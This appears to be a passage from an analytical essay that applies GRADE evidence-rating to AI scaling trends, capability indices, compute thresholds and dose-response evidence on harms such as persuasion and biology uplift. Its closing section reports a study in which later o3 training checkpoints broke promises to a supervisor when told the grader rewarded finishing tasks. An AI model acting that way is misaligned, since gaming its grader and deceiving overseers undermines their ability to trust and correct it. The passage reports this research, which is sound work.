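Newer results are more encouraging when researchers keep the source of the training data fixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark performance against loss and found that models that had seen the same text several times fell on the same curve as models that had seen paraphrases of it. For some of these benchmarks, however, it measured performance by how well the models predicted the correct text, a smooth metric that avoids the problem the metric argument describes. A loss curve is good evidence about a task only after someone has established how performance on that task relates to loss, using the same kind of data and the same test.

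### What a GRADE rater could conclude

Developers don't usually assign compute at random, but randomising would probably add little, because an untrained model has no age, habits or illnesses that could affect its dose of compute. A rater could reasonably start this evidence at high certainty, as for a randomised trial, and then look for reasons to rate it down.

A dose-response gradient therefore adds little evidence against confounding, because assigning the doses has already removed most of that concern. Developers may still have treated the models differently, for example by tuning the large ones more carefully. If they trained the large models last, those may also have had better software or cleaner data. Under GRADE, these faults would count as risk of bias.

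A regular gradient shouldn't cancel downgrades for faults such as poor tuning either. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the faults produced a gradient at least as regular as the correct one. A rater who lowered the certainty for poor tuning and then raised it for a smooth curve would be using a product of the fault as evidence against it.

The rating also depends on the outcome. Several teams using different data and methods have found that more compute lowers pretraining loss, so the certainty of that claim is high within the range they tested. But loss is only a substitute outcome for a particular ability, as bone density is for fractures. A rater would lower the certainty of a claim about that ability for indirectness unless researchers had measured it in the same series of models.

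### Between and beyond the tested scales

In scaling experiments, researchers can check how well a gradient predicts results between and beyond the tested doses by holding back some runs and predicting their results. Videau and colleagues did this with 404 existing runs (set 1) and 134 of their own (set 2). The table gives the average error in predicted loss.

| Runs to predict | 2022 formula, set 1 | 2022 formula, set 2 | New formula, set 1 | New formula, set 2 |
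|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the tested range | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Larger models | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| More data | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Far beyond the range in both | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Far beyond, fitted only to cheap runs | 9.8% | 14.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Both formulas are very accurate within the tested range. Outside it, predictions depend heavily on which formula the researchers chose, and a good fit inside the range is a poor guide to that choice. The 2022 formula had an R² of at least 0.99 on both full sets, but its error on the most distant runs was three to six times its error inside the range.

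The new formula did better, but the evidence for distant predictions is limited. The first set had only seven distant runs, and the second had three. Those three used only about ten times the compute of the largest run in the main grid, so they don't test predictions very far beyond it.

Errors of a few per cent matter at large scales, where the gains are also a few per cent. The next table compares the original 2022 fit, using its unrounded values, with the corrected fit of Besiroglu and colleagues. The last model in the table has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, and so 100 times its compute.

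| Model | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

(Chinchilla's loss was 1.94 in the earlier calculation because the published exponents were rounded.) The two fits use largely the same training runs and agree almost exactly on the small model, which is well inside the range of the data. On the largest model they differ by 0.08. Using 100 times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.11 in one fit and 0.09 in the other, so the disagreement is nearly as large as the effect. A 5% error in the loss would also be about that large.

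Predictions about how to use compute can differ even more. Videau and colleagues calculate that at the scale of the largest current models, the best ratios of data to parameters under the 2022 formula and the new one differ 100-fold.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling laws would eventually fail, because their law for compute implied that loss would fall below what their law for data allowed. The two curves crossed at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers expected the laws to break down at or before that point. The largest training runs have since used more than 100 times as much compute. Models continued to improve, but developers had also stopped following the 2020 paper's advice about how little data to use, so the continued progress doesn't show that the original trend could safely be extrapolated.

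Some extrapolations have succeeded. Porian and colleagues correctly predicted the loss of a model trained with about three times the compute of their largest earlier measurements. The fitted law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* transferred across a tenfold range of model sizes. Chinchilla tested a longer extrapolation. The largest runs in one of the methods behind it used 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the recommendation for Chinchilla extended the trend almost 200-fold. But that recommendation predicted which of two models would be better, which is easier than predicting an exact loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the trend bend slightly at higher compute, so lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different optimal sizes.

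This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

A rater could therefore give the same experiment several ratings. If developers keep their methods and data the same, certainty is high that a model between two tested scales will have a loss within about 1% of the prediction. Certainty is fairly high that a model with ten times the compute of the largest tested one will have a lower loss, but only moderate that the loss will fall by the amount the formula predicts. The published grids of runs end at around 10²² operations, and the largest models use 10,000 times as much, so an outsider who has only those grids can have only low certainty in an exact prediction at that scale. A developer with well-tuned runs at 10²⁵ operations can extrapolate over a much shorter range,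 and could justify a higher rating with the same formula.

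## Capability trends across released models

Most charts of AI progress plot the scores of models released by many developers against training compute or release date. Data and training methods also vary across these models, so a GRADE rater would treat such a chart as a non-randomised study and start it at low certainty, even though controlled experiments have established that more compute lowers pretraining loss.

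### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Old and new models have rarely taken the same useful tests, because strong models all score close to 100% on easy benchmarks and weak models all score close to zero on hard ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. In the basic version, Epoch gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once:

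expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 12%, 50% and 88%. Epoch can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models were tested on benchmarks from both models' sets.

The units are arbitrary because two models fix the scale. In Epoch's data from September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, so neither score has an error margin. Ten points is half the distance between them, and it makes no sense to call a model with 156 points 20% more capable than one with 130.

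Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 164 on software benchmarks, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Astra's lead came from other areas such as mathematics, where it scored 170. A higher index score therefore need not mean that a model has improved at the task someone cares about.

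METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with more natural units. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model they fit a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. That figure is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model worked. The model fails about half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it is reliable on them. If *b* is 0.6,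 the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only about 29 minutes.

That figure is a year old, and newer models are much stronger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, the data can't show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. Longer tasks would help, but each one requires paying people for days or weeks of work.

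The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR takes as the average of successful attempts. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that depends on task length could change the growth rate. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler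 had no data to test this.

### The trend lines

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that had the highest ECI on release. The frontier rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. A later estimate of the same trend, quoted in November 2026, was 16.6 points a year. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good results.

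A trend line fitted only to record-setting models can hide a pause. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten it by mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5. The models that fell short in those two months did not affect the slope. Two large jumps followed. Extended to 9 November, Epoch's line predicts about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Epoch changed its scoring method in between, but this shifted stronger models' scores by only about one point on average.

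In a separate analysis, Epoch AI checked four measures for a change in the pace of progress and found a change in three, including ECI and time horizons. The fourth, based on the machine learning tasks in WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. On these tasks, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress there didn't speed up because RL training hasn't focused on such conditions.

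### GRADE's five checks

| Check | What the trend lines offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable model, enough doses | 23 record-holders fit two straight lines against date, but many developers don't publish their compute | Met for date, doubtful for compute |
| No serious confounding | Algorithms, data, further training, tools and computing at the time of use all improved along with training compute | Not met |
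| No ecological bias | The line joins the best models of different developers | Doubtful |
| Similar gradient in other data | Three of four measures sped up, but developers sped up at different times | Partly met |
| Indirect support | Controlled experiments show that compute lowers loss | Met for some effect, not for its size |

Under GRADE's guidance, the second row is enough to stop a rater from rating up.

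The doubt about ecological bias comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, where the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 break was really in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Epoch's scores fit this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. These slopes depend heavily on the dates chosen, but they show how a line for the whole industry can look regular even though neither company followed it. This can happen because OpenAI held most of the records after its speed-up, and Anthropic took the lead after its later one.

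### Is compute the coffee or the cigarette?

More compute improves otherwise similar models, whereas in the coffee example coffee had no effect and smoking produced the gradient. But comparisons across released models overstate the effect of compute, because developers with the most compute also tend to have more researchers, better data and more money for testing, and later models benefit from everything the field has learned.

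Three pairs of models in Epoch's data show the separate influences. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so outsiders can estimate it when a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

| Models compared | Main difference | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | Tenfold compute, same data and methods | 98.4 → 113.6 |
| Falcon-180B and Llama 3 8B | About a fifth of the compute, seven months later | 111.7 → 116.3 |
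| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Same pretrained model, more RL | 133.1 → 139.7 |

The Llama 2 comparison is close to a controlled experiment, and the larger model scored 15 points higher. But the difference in the second pair runs opposite to what compute alone would predict, and in the third the score rose by almost seven points in a month with no extra pretraining.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a tenfold gain in compute or in algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points, *k*. Efficiency here means how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability. If compute grows *c*-fold a year and efficiency *s*-fold, the yearly gain is *k* × (log *c* + log *s*). Someone who plots scores against compute alone divides that gain by log *c*, and gets

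apparent slope = *k* × (1 + log *s* / log *c*)

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by *k* = 8 points, and that compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold each year. Scores then rise by 8 × (0.653 + 0.477) = 9.0 points a year. A plot of scores against compute would show a gain of 13.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is 73% too high because it includes the gains from efficiency.

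More recent estimates make the problem worse, or at least less certain. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year. In an article on what it calls the least understood driver of AI progress, Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

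| Yearly gain in efficiency | Overstatement if compute grows fivefold |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 43% |
| 3-fold | 68% |
| 5-fold | 100% |
| 10-fold | 143% |

The supply of chips could also change the size of the overstatement. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in training compute slowed to the same rate while efficiency still tripled each year, the overstatement would be 120%.

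Statistical adjustment can't easily separate the effects of compute and efficiency on capability. If both grow at steady rates, they always rise together, and no regression on frontier models can distinguish their effects. Researchers need models that don't follow this pattern, such as small new ones and large old ones, but these are unusual in other ways too. Small new models, for example, often learn from the outputs of larger ones, so their recorded dose omits part of the compute used to produce them.

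A cleaner approach is to hold the outcome fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, so improvements come from better methods rather than a bigger budget. An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* sorts these improvements into human and AI contributions. But a method that works on a small model may have a larger or smaller effect on a large one.

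Gains can't always be divided between algorithms and compute, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If a developer adopts the design and also increases compute from the smaller run to the larger one, the design's benefit grows only because compute did. That extra gain could be credited to either the algorithm or the compute, so there is no single answer to how much each contributed, although both have real effects.

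Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of what came afterwards. It covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model, and the fit was close (R² = 0.90). Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) took place at constant loss.

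Better algorithms and more compute can both lower pretraining loss, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of compute. But if about half of the trend in these models came from outside pretraining, pretraining compute can have caused at most the other half. The estimate is rough because it uses only 19 models, many from a few developers. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed models.

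### Why loss fell faster in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, data that outsiders usually lack (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss, which the post calls log-perplexity, was measured on a fixed set of text that the models had not seen. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model that produced major results in mathematics had about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

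*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten.

Scaling laws suggest that we should expect a slowdown. Under the 2020 law, in which loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, fivefold growth in compute each year lowers the loss by about 8% of its current value, so each fall is smaller than the last. Starting from 0.90, the yearly falls would be 0.070, 0.064 and 0.059. Neither observed rate fits this pattern. For compute alone to produce those rates under this law, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow only 1.6-fold a year before 2026 and then about 45-fold a year. These figures are only a rough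 guide because the law came from different text and sets no minimum loss.

The slow early rate is also an average of two very different periods. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, less than it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

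*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers one explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and a large amount of unused compute within a few months. If so, the compute gradient may not have changed at all, because the dose and the response both stayed nearly flat and then jumped. Another possibility is that the methods improved abruptly, so that the same compute now reduces loss much more than it did in 2024. OpenAI's chart plots models by release date, and outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing the compute behind each model.

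Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an improved model can have the same loss per token as its predecessor. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this, which would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train more heavily on code and so do better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results weaken that objection, since loss on code, web text and other material moved closely together across the open models. Loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 for Anthropic's models, though less clearly than for OpenAI's.

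Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR research note on why neither ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when OpenAI's loss began improving faster. The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and the balance between the two has shifted.

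*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. Jared Kaplan led the work on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

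Capability rose quickly for nearly three years while OpenAI's loss barely moved, and then loss fell quickly with no clear change in how fast capability rose. The controlled experiments can still be right about compute and loss, but a rater can no longer assume that the steady rise in ECI reflects the same gradient. Different causes seem to have driven that rise at different times, so its slope is poor evidence for the effect of any one of them.

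### Forecasting without a cause

People who extrapolate these trends can reasonably reply that a forecaster needs a stable trend but doesn't need to know its cause. In 1981, knowing how much coffee a person drank could have slightly improved a prediction of their pancreatic cancer risk, even if coffee was harmless. Similarly, if compute, algorithms and RL all keep improving as they have, a forecaster doesn't need to know how much each contributes. The ECI trend continued even after the factors driving it changed.

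The reply is sound as long as the causes keep moving together, which they didn't in 2024. Extending Epoch's line for models without reasoning to November 2026 would have given about 146 points for the best model, but the actual figure was 174. The earlier scores contained no sign of this change, because it came from outside the trend, when developers started using RL on a large scale. Judging whether the next two years will resemble the last two therefore requires asking which causes could change.

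Forecasters also need to specify whether they are predicting benchmark performance or ordinary work, because a forecast could be right about the first and years out on the second. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even the smaller gap is about five doublings. Different definitions of a task and of success may explain part of the gap, but METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs.

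A rater could therefore have high certainty that the best ECI score a year from now will be above 174, and moderate certainty that it will be at least 184. The same data give only low certainty about how much of the increase would disappear if compute stopped growing.

### Limits on compute and loss

That last question matters for anyone who wants to intervene. If a treaty froze the compute of the largest training runs after a period of fivefold growth a year, the simple model above implies that progress would continue at 41% of its old pace if efficiency tripled each year, and at 59% if efficiency grew tenfold. Someone who took the plot of capability against compute at face value would expect progress to stop. The true slowdown might be larger than the model implies, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms and some algorithms help only at large scale.

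Legal thresholds based on training compute become less reliable markers of capability as training gets more efficient. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes about 4 × 10²³ three years later. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it takes 10²². DeepSeek-R1's pretrained model used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the EU threshold, but R1's ECI is 13.5 points above that of GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

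Compute thresholds can still help a regulator decide which models to examine first. That is a forecast, and it needs only a correlation between compute and capability among current models. Compute is also useful here because a developer knows it before training ends. The correlation changes as methods improve, so the regulator has to update the threshold. California's definition includes the compute for later fine-tuning and RL, which brings the legal dose closer to the dose that affects capability. A government relies on compute being the main cause of capability only when it uses the threshold as a cap and expects the cap to hold capability down.

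Pachocki proposes comparing developers by loss and agreeing on common limits for it. This avoids part of this problem, because better pretraining algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, but it leaves out everything after pretraining. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Lorica reports that Anthropic has pointed out that such a cap would give companies time to find better training methods and a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. A company might also raise its measured loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be as capable as any other model.

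## Whether harm rises with the dose

Governments would cap compute or loss to prevent harm, but neither pretraining loss nor an ECI score measures harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that scaling laws predict technical metrics, not the value users get from a model. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. Harm could also diverge from test scores.

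### Stand-in outcomes

Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome that matters is slow or rare. A cancer trial can show within months whether a drug delays tumour growth, but it may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often use tumour progression as a stand-in for survival. But a drug can slow a tumour without extending patients' lives, for instance if its side effects are severe.

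MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, a help page for writers of medical guidelines, gives an example with more steps. Some drugs for chronic kidney failure reduce the body's load of calcium and phosphate, which should reduce the hardening of blood vessels and in turn prevent events such as heart attacks. If a trial measures only hardening, the last step is still an assumption.

GRADE treats such evidence as indirect. In *Core GRADE 5* (2025), Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues are more concerned about stand-ins than about other indirect outcomes, such as those measured after too short a follow-up. The more likely it is that the effect on the real outcome differs substantially from the measured effect, the stronger the case for rating down. Evidence can also be indirect because the studies used a different dose from the one in question. Raters can check whether the effect changes with dose if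 the studies covered both low and high doses. If everyone had the same dose, they have to reason from mechanisms, which is less secure.

A regular gradient can make raters more certain that the dose affects the stand-in measure, but not that it affects harm. In AI, there are several steps between compute and harm. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss raises test scores, higher scores may mean that people can do more with the model, and some of those people may do harm. A few experiments have measured outcomes from the later steps.

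### Professionals with larger and smaller models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or no model. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Translators who had been slower than average on an unaided first task saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

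A larger follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), had less clear results. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes, using one of 13 models or none. People finished 8% faster for each year newer their model was (p ≈ 0.04). Tenfold more compute cut the time by about 6% (p = 0.31), which implies an interval from roughly a 16% cut to a 6% increase. That interval includes both no effect and the effect on translators.

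Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but the compute estimate is too imprecise to support such an exact split. Random assignment stops better workers from choosing better models, but it can't separate the effect of a model's compute from that of its methods.

The results for quality are more surprising. For the analytical tasks, expert graders also marked answers that the models had produced alone.

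| Who did the task | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the grades of people who used those models didn't rise at all. The first gradient was therefore a poor stand-in for the second, even though the tasks and grading scale were the same.

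People improved the weaker models' answers but made the stronger models' answers worse, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. The quality of their work may therefore not stay flat as models improve. If users learn to leave good answers alone, or hand over the whole task, it could start to rise with the quality of the model.

These outcomes are benefits, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse. A fraudster might save as much time as a translator, but other things could limit how much fraud succeeds.

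### Persuasion

Persuasion is closer to a harm people worry about. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

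The models differed in both compute and post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers gave a set of open models identical post-training.

| Models | Extra persuasion per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
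| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the best evidence of a gradient. It covers at least ten models whose compute varied about 5,000-fold, and the line rises by almost 7 points over that range. The models came from two families, Qwen and Llama, and their pretraining still differed in some ways.

Among models post-trained by their own developers, the gradient could be zero. The interval is wide, but the gradient was statistically significantly different from the one for models with identical post-training. Two versions of GPT-4o show why compute predicts so little here. They were thought to be equal in scale, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

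Post-training can also make up for a lack of compute. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the older GPT-4o. A compute limit meant to curb persuasion would therefore miss a model like this.

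The researchers found a plausible mechanism in the number of factual claims the models made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the amount of information explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

A change on a survey scale is still only an indirect measure of how people vote. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, so the change wasn't just politeness at the end of a conversation. But the participants were paid, and many voters might not spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot. A rater would therefore lower the certainty of a claim about elections for indirectness.

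AI is already very persuasive in such conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it beat a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. That result doesn't show how much of its persuasiveness came from compute.

### Truthfulness and size

A gradient can even change direction when developers change their methods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models for one kind of harm, repeating common misconceptions. It used 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The models had learned to predict human text, and larger models were better at reproducing the mistakes in it.

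A rater in 2021 could have called this a dose-response gradient, since larger models gave more false answers in several model families and there was a plausible mechanism. The pattern applied only to models with little or no post-training. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after post-training.

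The persuasion experiments contain a newer version of this comparison. Larger models made more accurate claims when all models had identical post-training, but accuracy did not consistently rise with size when models had their developers' own post-training. In one study, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, about the same share as for a small Llama model. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

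Increasing model size therefore made results worse in 2021 and better in 2025. Both findings can be correct because they describe the effect of size under different training methods.

### A null result with 153 novices

The gap between a test and the real outcome matters most in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks with or without access to language models. Access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16, but answering questions is only a proxy for working in a laboratory.

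*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured laboratory work directly. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The RR was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

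This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. *Core GRADE 2* (2025) has raters lower the certainty if the interval crosses the smallest effect that would matter. Here the interval includes both a doubling of success and a fall of three quarters. Schünemann and colleagues advise raters to consider lowering the certainty by two levels when there are very few events and the interval includes both appreciable benefit and harm. Nine completions are very few, so a well-run trial that started at high certainty would end at low.

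The absolute difference is more informative, with an interval from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. The researchers planned the trial assuming a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and we can be fairly sure that no rise that large occurred.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

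We can learn very little about a gradient from a result at one dose. The effect could be zero at every dose, start only above some threshold, or already be rising too slowly for the trial to detect. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Suppose three generations of models multiply the 6.6% success rate by 1.4, 2 and 2.8. In trials of this size, we would expect about 7, 10 and 14 people with AI to succeed, compared with 5 without it. Only the last result would be statistically significant, so a steady rise would look like a sudden jump.

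Hong and colleagues also looked for a gradient within the AI group, where use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. They checked one task, growing cells, and people who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at it. They think this is evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the odds ratio was 1.39 with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which doesn't rule one out. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and someone whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

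The models' age is a further problem. Guyatt and colleagues describe antibody drugs that reduced deaths from COVID-19 in trials in 2020 and 2021. When the omicron variant spread, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies no longer neutralised the virus well, and a guideline panel treated the old trials as very indirect evidence. The novices' trial has aged in a similar way, because GPT-5 became available to them only two weeks before the trial ended and the best models are now much stronger. The trial is still good evidence about mid-2025, but it can't show what novices could do with current models.

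### Later training and the grader

The dose can also be the amount of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them with invented documents. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents stating that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while its leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking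 the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more training, the model broke more promises in one condition and fewer in the other, so this isn't a gradient in dishonesty. The model's honesty depended increasingly on what it had learned about the grader. That is still worrying, because a version from late in training could behave well in every test where the grader rewards honesty, and badly once the reward changes.

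Two stages are too few for a credible gradient, but the researchers also tested four stages on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents again set two authorities against each other. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader, whether its opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed much less. This second comparison serves as a control, like the cancers that smoking doesn't cause, because all the gaps should have grown if later versions had merely absorbed the documents better.

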